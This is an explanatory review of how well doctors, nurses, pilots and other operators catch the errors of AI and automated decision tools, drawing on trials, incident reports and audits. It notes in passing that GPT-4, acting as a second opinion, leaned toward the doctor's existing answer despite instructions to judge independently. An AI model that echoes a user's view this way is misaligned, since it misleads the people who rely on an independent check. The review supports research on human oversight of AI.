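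The median score was 76 per cent for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers estimated that it outscored the doctors working without it by 16 points, but the model was run so few times that the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Part of the gap may therefore reflect skill in using a chatbot rather than judgment about its answers.

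Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap with a better procedure. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess a case itself, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and the study used the same marking scheme as before. A member of the research team showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the system.

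Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85 per cent. Those who first wrote down their own answers scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's opinion and 82 per cent after. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group's final score. Better procedure clearly helped the doctors approach the AI's level, but they did not exceed it.

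The transcripts also suggested that when the AI gave the second opinion, it leaned towards what the doctor had already written, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation counts some of the evidence twice.

A more recent experiment lets us calculate the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each, 736 decisions in total. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own answer.

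The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved and only one got worse, so a trial that compared doctors with and without CORA would show a clear benefit. But the counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had copied it every time.

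The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, a catch rate of 34 per cent. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, a wrongful override rate of about 10 per cent. Under the joint error formula, a check with those rates reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5 per cent of the time.

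The main problem was that doctors who started with a wrong answer often did not accept CORA's correct one. This happened in 61 of the 67 wrongful overrides. Few doctors abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared.

CORA was running on Llama-4 Scout, which is not among the strongest models. On a larger set of the same kind of questions, CORA running on GPT-5 was right 93 per cent of the time. If doctors had the same catch and override rates with that version, the joint error rate would be about 14 per cent, twice the AI's own. Doctors might defer more to a better AI, but only if they could tell it was better.

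| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

These are small experiments with written cases and questions, and none followed patients. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for trials up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed studies that qualified. The two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and treatment together showed a gain of about 5 points from the AI, but the researchers' prediction for a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the person and the AI together did not always do better.

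### Dividing the work in radiology

The best evidence for dividing the work comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk to determine how many radiologists would read each one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

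With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual arrangement. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, from two per woman to about 1.1. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

Finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if more also appeared between screening rounds. Some of these interval cancers are ones that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that screening with the AI was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with the AI.

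The trial shows that an AI can take over the decision about where radiologists should spend their time, while radiologists still make the diagnosis. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had an AI as their only reader. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so some of the additional cancers may be of that kind.

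Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for giving AI and radiologists separate roles, instead of having both interpret the same scan. The experiments above give a good reason for this, since people are often bad at judging whether they or the AI is right. A radiologist has to make that judgment when both read a scan, but not when each has a separate job.

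There is still little direct evidence for separating roles. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI beforehand. On average, these pairs beat the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. Their 2026 analysis found that pairs did better when the work was divided to some degree. They call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways, and because they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

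Separating the roles of the person and the AI also means that no one checks the AI's work. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings on the spot. It missed about one in eight of the people who had the disease (a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent). Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen to patients without the system. A specialist might find more cases, but many people may never see one.

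### Does it follow that the AI should take over?

Thomas Malone, one of the researchers behind both meta-analyses, says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that giving up on combining people with AI would be the wrong lesson for organisations to draw. Even if a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone in an experiment, several gaps remain before concluding that the AI should act alone.

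The experiments compare the pair with whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate alone, and nobody knows which that is until the results are in. Suppose a website must choose between two reviewers, one as accurate as the AI (73 per cent) and one as accurate as the people (55 per cent), but doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random would give an average accuracy of 64 per cent, so the website would do better to use the pair, with its accuracy of 69 per cent. It should choose a single reviewer only if it is at least 78 per cent sure of having picked the more accurate one.

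That is a good argument for keeping the person while the AI is untested, but testing weakens it. The "better of the two" is the one with the higher average over a whole experiment, so a hospital can identify it with a pilot study on its own cases, without needing to know who is right about each patient. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and its article recommends randomised experiments that compare the human, the AI and the pair.

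If we pick the better of the person and the AI after measuring both, we slightly overstate how accurate it is. Suppose each is really right 70 per cent of the time, and luck typically moves each measured score by 3 points. The higher of the two scores will then average about 71.7 per cent. If the two working together are also right 70 per cent of the time, they will seem nearly 2 points worse. This bias matters when the person and the AI are close in accuracy, but it cannot explain a gap like the one between 76 and 92 per cent.

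The lack of context in test cases is a more serious problem. In the GPT-4 trial, the doctors and the model read the same few paragraphs. A doctor who meets a patient might notice that the patient gets breathless when undressing, or that his wife looks sceptical when he says how much he drinks. A clinician also had to examine the original patients and decide what to write down, so even the model that worked "alone" depended on that work. In some tasks, the AI can't work alone at all. Sánchez reports a trial of 685 patients in which doctors steered the camera during a colonoscopy while an AI pointed out growths. The AI's help raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

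People may have context the AI lacks, which is a strong reason to have them gather information but a weaker reason to let them make every final decision. A doctor who overrides the AI because she has seen something missing from its input is adding evidence, but if she just has a different hunch about the same scan, she usually isn't, unless she is better at reading scans. To distinguish these cases, hospitals could ask doctors to record any information they had that the AI lacked, then check how often each kind of override was right.

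Another objection is that the participants often had little to lose. Many were students or crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and the experiments varied in how they rewarded good answers. Some evidence supports this objection, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because the pair did very well in the bird experiment, which drew on the same pool of people as the hotel review experiment. The doctors in the diagnosis trials were also professionals doing something close to their own job, although no patient's life depended on their answers.

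Higher stakes might make people more careful but no better at telling when the AI is wrong. Higher stakes could even increase wrongful overrides, if In-Mind is right that people override partly because they feel responsible.

Lack of practice may matter more than lack of motivation. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. In the only ten studies that gave such feedback, the human–AI pairs beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.12 on average, while in the others they fell short by 0.17.

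Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied the feedback at random, so this is only a hint. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. A person who works with the same AI for years could well become a better checker than these experiments suggest. But that depends on finding out who was right, which in many critical tasks happens late or never. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not learn of the mistake until the cancer appears a year or more later. Practice on old cases with known outcomes would be a sensible substitute.

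Finally, an average can hide the cases in which a person prevents a terrible mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that in high-stakes work, it may be worth including people who reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. In the CORA experiment, doctors reached the right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but they also made the 67 wrongful overrides. Their checks were therefore worthwhile only if the errors they prevented were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the errors they introduced.

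That condition will hold in some jobs, for example where the AI errs by missing tumours and the doctor errs by ordering unnecessary scans. But anyone who wants to keep the person for this reason has to show that the errors the person corrects are the serious ones, and the accuracy figures from these trials can't show that.

Whether people correct an AI's error also depends on whether the evidence seems to support it. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether the sources that CORA cited supported its answer. Among cases where the doctor began with the right answer and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

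## Why do operators miss a tool's errors?

Operators miss some of a tool's errors because they overlook visible signs of them, and others because the display shows no sign that anything is wrong. Most experiments deal with overlooked signs, because researchers can't show that people should have caught an error unless they gave them a way to catch it. The evidence on hidden errors comes mainly from accident investigations and audits of tools already in use.

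### When attention goes elsewhere

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the standard explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time. An operator usually has too many jobs to give each one full attention. If a machine does one of them and is nearly always right, the operator's attention moves to the others. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it. Some people even look at a reading that contradicts the machine and still fail to take it in.

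Operators can have good reason to watch a reliable machine less closely. If 1 in 100 checks of a gauge would find a problem, and an alarm catches 94 per cent of problems and never sounds falsely, then the chance of a problem while the alarm is silent is only about 1 in 1,650. A busy operator has more useful things to do than check that gauge. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "complacency" is often the wrong explanation for missed events, which may instead result from complex reasoning under uncertainty. But even when relying on the alarm is sensible, an operator who does so will miss almost every problem that the alarm misses.

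*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on the subject, in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computer that monitored the instruments, announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong, and told them that the other instruments never were.

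*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, records 100 events over eight flights. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 94% | 82% |
| 6 that the monitor failed to announce | 59% | 97% |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 35% | No instruction to follow |
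| All 100, on the researchers' scoring | 89% | 84% |

The students with the monitor missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without one missed only 3 per cent of the same events. The students with the monitor also obeyed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong. Only one student obeyed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all of them.

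The monitor still helped overall, because it improved performance on the 88 ordinary events by more than it reduced performance on the other 12. The abstract of the published paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the unannounced events but not of the total.

Off-loading responsibility to the monitor seems to explain these errors better than excessive faith in it. Students who said that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But on average, the students underestimated the monitor, thinking that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) relates the off-loading to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. People clap less loudly with others than alone, and they may treat a computer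 as another member of the group. The comparison is plausible, but the students answered the questionnaire after flying, so those who had stopped watching the gauges may just have been describing what they did.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no sign that pairs of students made fewer errors than those flying alone.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. On simulated flights, the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure, so more knowledge of it would not have helped them.

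### Doctors who received wrong advice

In medicine, researchers have tested this by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that describes how suspicious a mammogram looks and what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

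| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the joint error formula to a tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases, or 30 per cent. Only the very experienced radiologists would improve on such a tool, and only by about one percentage point. The others would make fewer errors by copying its answers, because they accept most of its mistakes and replace about a fifth of its correct answers.

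The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent overstates how much the wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy. The two figures come from different mammograms, and the higher one includes the help of correct suggestions, so neither is what the radiologists would have scored alone. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

The 30 per cent error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use, but it is unclear which way this biases the result. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have many chances to become suspicious, so they might accept mistakes even more readily from a tool that was wrong once a month.

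Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions for six written cases, while the other half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. Even after this training, those with access to the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage.

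The source of the advice may matter less than the name "automation bias" suggests. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital therefore would not avoid the problem by going back to second opinions from colleagues. However, a single AI product can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while different colleagues tend to make different mistakes.

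People also correct fewer errors when correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The medical-education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that clinicians defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

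### Nurses and the red bar

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran the largest of these medical experiments, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Some of the patients had gone on to have an emergency, and a good nurse would give high ratings to those patients and low ratings to the others.

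All participants could see the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared showing these data alone, with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant readings, and with both. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey and his colleagues report that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's own account, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), rounds these figures to 50 to 60 per cent better and over 100 per cent worse.

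These percentages measure how far the AI moved participants' ratings compared with how well they could tell the two groups of patients apart without it, not the share of correct answers, so a loss can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that without AI, participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. An accurate prediction that raises their concern for an emergency patient by 1.8 points is a gain of 60 per cent. A misleading prediction that lowers it by 3 points is a loss of 100 per cent, and the emergency patient gets the same rating as a typical patient who is in no danger. At a loss of 120 per cent, the rating falls to 3.4, and participants are less concerned about the emergency patient than about the typical patient.

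The figures therefore do not show that every nurse failed or how many patients would have been harmed. To work out that number, a hospital would have to know the rating at which its nurses call a doctor.

Nurses working without the AI could easily assess many of the cases it got wrong. Morey and his colleagues write that nurses misjudged those same cases when a misleading prediction appeared beside them. The prediction changed how nurses interpreted the same vital signs.

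The annotations were supposed to let nurses check the prediction against the patient's data. They made no significant difference when the prediction was also on the screen, even where the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the display. This may be right, but the experiment did not compare the red bar with a less conspicuous one. The annotations were also AI output, and on their own they moved judgments in the same way as the predictions, though less, so they were not an independent check.

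Morey and his colleagues deny that laziness was to blame. Their further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was right or wrong, and that they had not consciously handed over the decision. If so, social loafing explains little of this result, even if it played a role in the flight simulator. If the problem is lack of effort, an operator who tries harder will catch more errors. But if the prediction changes how the vital signs look to the nurse, she may study them carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

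Poor recognition of errors would also explain why doctors in the CORA experiment accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. Telling such doctors to be more sceptical would make them catch more errors but also override more correct answers.

Most of the study's participants were undergraduates, and its 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do. The cases were also records of past patients, so participants couldn't check on the patients in person.

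### Testing on good, mediocre and bad output

The nursing study used joint activity testing, a method Morey, Rayo and Woods have been developing since 2020. The tester first collects cases on which the AI does well, cases on which its output is mediocre, and cases on which it is badly wrong. People then work through all of them with and without the AI. The tester reports how much the AI helped or harmed at each of these levels, without merging the results into one average.

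Suppose a tool raises nurses' performance by 60 per cent on 95 of 100 patients and lowers it by 110 per cent on the other five. The average gain of 51.5 per cent would look excellent, even though nurses would rate emergencies among those five patients as less worrying than ordinary cases.

The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and it needs people who know the field well enough to choose the cases. Its inventors are also building software to support it, so they have an interest in its success. Its main weakness is that testers can include only failures someone has already found or imagined. The researchers accept this, saying that no test before deployment can cover everything and that the aim should be to learn whether people can recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

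### Errors that the display hides

In most experiments so far, the operator could have found the error by looking elsewhere on the screen. Hidden errors have several causes, and a good operator can do more about some causes than others.

One reason is that when a tool gives no alarm, operators can't tell whether nothing is wrong or the tool has missed something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent by themselves but only 39 per cent with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI mistakes, and the missed cancers were still visible on the films. Mammogram readers have to look at every film, so they have a chance to find what the AI missed, which someone who monitors 40 patients through an alarm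 does not.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long a tool's missed cases can go unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor could see that a particular alert was false, but finding the overall miss rate required counting missed cases across many patients. Doctors saw patients one at a time, and the tool didn't list those it had failed to flag.

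A second cause is that a wrong answer can look plausible, so the operator sees it but notices nothing odd. The medical article *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automatic readings of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent. Clinicians presumably caught the other errors because they had the trace and a trained person can read it quickly.

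A language model's diagnosis is often harder to check than a mark on a scan. A doctor can look at a spot that a tool has circled, but Sánchez suggests that checking a fluent paragraph recommending a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. If he is right, doctors can't tell that a plausible answer is wrong unless they have time to redo the whole diagnosis, and those who do have time gain little from the tool.

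Bad input data can hide an error even from an operator who repeats the tool's work. If a sensor sticks, an operator who redoes the calculation with the same reading will get the same wrong result and seem to confirm it. The data can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In an audit that Sánchez summarises, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on them as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A nurse who used the list could not have noticed the error from the scores, because they predicted spending correctly.

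A machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles when its outermost right engine lost power. The left engines now produced more thrust than the right, which pushed the aircraft to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, and it held the altitude while the aircraft slowed.

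The crew were busy with the engine when the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, which removed the correction that had been keeping the aircraft level. The aircraft rolled to the right and dived about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. They landed in San Francisco with two people seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

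The crew knew that the engine had failed, but the autopilot hid how much the failure mattered by keeping the aircraft flying almost normally while its margin of safety shrank. The crew could still see that the control wheel was turned to the left and that the airspeed was falling. With time and attention to spare, the captain could have worked out what was happening, so the Board was entitled to fault his monitoring. But an aircraft that is flying level gives a busy pilot little reason to look for trouble. The better a machine compensates for a problem, the later the operator notices it, and the less room there is to recover when the machine reaches its limit.

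### Are experts at their own work less biased?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that looked for it but did not find it. The exact count is unreliable because their list repeats one study and their subgroups add up to ten, but they noticed a pattern in who took part in the studies.

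Five of the studies that found bias recruited crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on work they did not normally do, such as labeling medical articles by topic. Only three gave experts a realistic version of their own job, and these found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of work.

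Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias in earlier studies could stem from participants having no reason to review the AI's advice properly. A crowdworker earns more by finishing quickly, and the quickest way is to accept the AI's answer. This is a good reason not to treat the rates from such experiments as estimates for a control room or a hospital. It applies partly to the students in the flight simulator, who participated for course credit.

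However, it can't explain every result. The pilots who shut down an engine and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were professionals doing a version of their own work, although nobody's life was at stake. The clinicians who accepted wrong electrocardiogram readings were treating patients. The studies that found no bias may also have used easier errors. An expert will reject advice that is obviously wrong, and Ziadeh and Knoche complain that hardly any studies report how complex the task was or how clear-cut the cases were, so we can't tell whether the experts resisted bias or just had easy mistakes to catch.

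Experience seems to help, as the very experienced radiologists caught errors at more than twice the rate of the inexperienced ones. But expertise and motivation can only help if the operator has evidence that could reveal the error.

### Why hidden errors count against both arrangements

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and nearly all of its errors are hidden, so the operator catches only 2 per cent of them. The operator also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the AI's correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors. The operator corrects one and spoils 9.5 correct answers, which leaves 58.5 errors, a joint error rate of 5.85 per cent compared with 5 per cent for the AI alone. To avoid making things worse, the operator would have to spoil no more than about 1 in 950 correct answers.

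An operator may learn from experience that overruling the machine rarely helps, and start to approve everything. The error rate then returns to 5 per cent, and the supervision costs a salary without preventing any errors. It can also cause harm indirectly if the hospital or the regulator counts the operator as a safeguard and so omits another that would have worked.

The low catch rate suggests that the operator is a poor supervisor, but it does not show that the AI is accurate enough to take over. On these figures, a takeover would remove the 9.5 errors that the operator adds, but the AI's own 50 errors would still reach the patient. That is an error rate of 5 per cent, which may be far too high for the task. A takeover may also remove the last person who could notice the consequences, such as a patient who gets worse despite a reassuring score.

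An unaided person may do better than the AI, whether or not the AI is supervised. If a doctor working without the tool would be wrong in 4 per cent of cases, she does better than both the AI alone, at 5 per cent, and the supervised AI, at 5.85 per cent. This is possible because someone who examines the patient may notice an error that someone watching the tool's output would miss. The students without a monitor noticed nearly all the events that the monitor would have failed to announce, and the breast-screening readers found more of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it.

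Those comparisons cover only the cases in which the tool failed, but the choice has to take all cases into account. In the flight simulator, the monitor was faulty on 12 per cent of events, and the students who had it still scored higher overall than those without it. If they had behaved the same way with a worse monitor, their advantage would have disappeared at a fault rate of about 20 per cent. The researchers counted a missed waypoint the same as a missed gauge, so the threshold would be much lower if the monitor failed on the dangerous events.

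Any comparison of the three arrangements also requires a set of correct answers that is independent of the tool and its sensors. Hospitals could have compiled one for the sepsis model at any time from the records of patients who turned out to have sepsis.

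## Can decision support be designed so that its errors show?

Better design can make some of a tool's errors easier to catch, but several popular remedies mainly change how often people follow the tool, which tends to raise or lower the catch rate and the wrongful override rate together. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the catch rate a person needs before checking is worthwhile, if all errors cost the same:

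required catch rate = (1 − e)w / e

If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the person changes 1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, the person has to correct more than 19 per cent of its errors for the two together to be more accurate than the AI alone. Anyone testing a remedy therefore has to measure both rates.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who decides before seeing the AI's answer has to look at the evidence, and can then compare their own opinion with the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three defendants. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. For the third defendant, its rating contradicted the statements.

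One group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. The other group saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgment.

| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

Judging first clearly protected people's initial judgment from the wrong rating, but much of the benefit disappeared once they saw it. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 had the right answer before seeing the rating and only 32 afterwards. The remaining difference between the groups, 43 against 34 per cent correct, could easily be due to chance.

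Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong rating. Most of the others who answered inaccurately (67 people) chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which the researchers counted as inaccurate. The advice made them unsure but didn't convince them. A surgeon must either operate or not, and we can't learn from this experiment what people who are unsure would do if they had to choose.

A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer statements, gave a similar result. Among people who judged the cases before seeing the AI's ratings, 31 per cent gave correct final answers on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

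Other evidence is mixed on whether people handle an AI's errors better when they answer before seeing its advice. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first did better when the AI was wrong, though they still followed some of its bad advice. The doctors in the CORA experiment also answered first, but they caught only 34 per cent of the AI's errors.

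Judging first also takes as long as working without the AI, and people dislike being made to do it, according to *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a dissertation that includes several studies of airline pilots.

The operator's first judgment may be more useful as a record to compare with the AI's answer than as a way to strengthen the operator's resolve. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and giving an auditor or committee the last word when the two disagree. In the CORA experiment, the doctor began with the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong. Sending every disagreement to a third person would therefore have flagged at least 52 per cent of CORA's errors.

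It would also have flagged 171 cases in which CORA was right and the doctor was wrong. At least 30 per cent of all decisions would have needed a third opinion, from someone able to tell which of the two was right. Nobody would have reviewed the cases in which the doctor and CORA chose the same wrong answer.

### Telling users how the tool errs

Operators who know that a tool often misses things can search harder when it raises no alarm, and those who know that it often raises false alarms can check its alarms more carefully. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) showed 70 people from a Canadian university sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. An automatic aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It had two settings, both of which were right on 83 per cent of images.

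| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Empty images with a box | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Mines without a box | 11 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Share of boxes that are false | 13% | 21% |
| Share of images without a box that contain a mine | 20% | 12% |

The last two rows, calculated from the first two, show that a well-informed user should be more suspicious of images without a box when false alarms are rare, and of the boxes when false alarms are common.

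The researchers told half of the participants the false-alarm rate and gave them a vaguer description of how the setting might affect the number of mines detected. These participants trusted the aid more. Their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same in both settings, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But the information did not make anyone better at telling mines from other objects.

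Participants were right on 81 or 82 per cent of images with the aid, depending on the setting, and on 84 per cent in a later round without it. Under the standard model of signal detection, an ideal user could have reached about 90 per cent by combining their own impression with the aid's, if the user's mistakes and the aid's were independent. The participants were novices still learning the task and received no feedback during the main rounds, so experienced operators might use the information better.

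Disclosure took no extra time, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small. But users can learn from a false-alarm rate only how many boxes are wrong, not which ones. Knowing that the aid misses mines among rocks would be more useful, because users can see which images contain rocks.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is supposed to expose a wrong answer by showing the bad reasoning behind it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this by asking 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right for 75 per cent of the cars, judged against the verdicts of three automotive experts. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw separate assessments the model had made from the photographs and from the technical details.

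People followed 69.9 per cent of correct advice without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance. Explanations therefore helped people make more correct decisions but did not make them measurably better at catching errors.

The full effect is easier to see by comparing the plainest display with the richest.

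| | Advice alone | With explanations and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 67% |
| Catch rate | 44% | 35% |
| Wrongful override rate | 32% | 23% |
| Catch rate needed to break even | 97% | 68% |

The richer display improved decisions because people accepted more of the AI's correct answers. A designer who measured only accuracy would miss that people also caught a smaller share of its errors. Even with this display, participants did worse than the AI alone. If the AI had been less accurate than the people using it, following it more often would have made their decisions worse.

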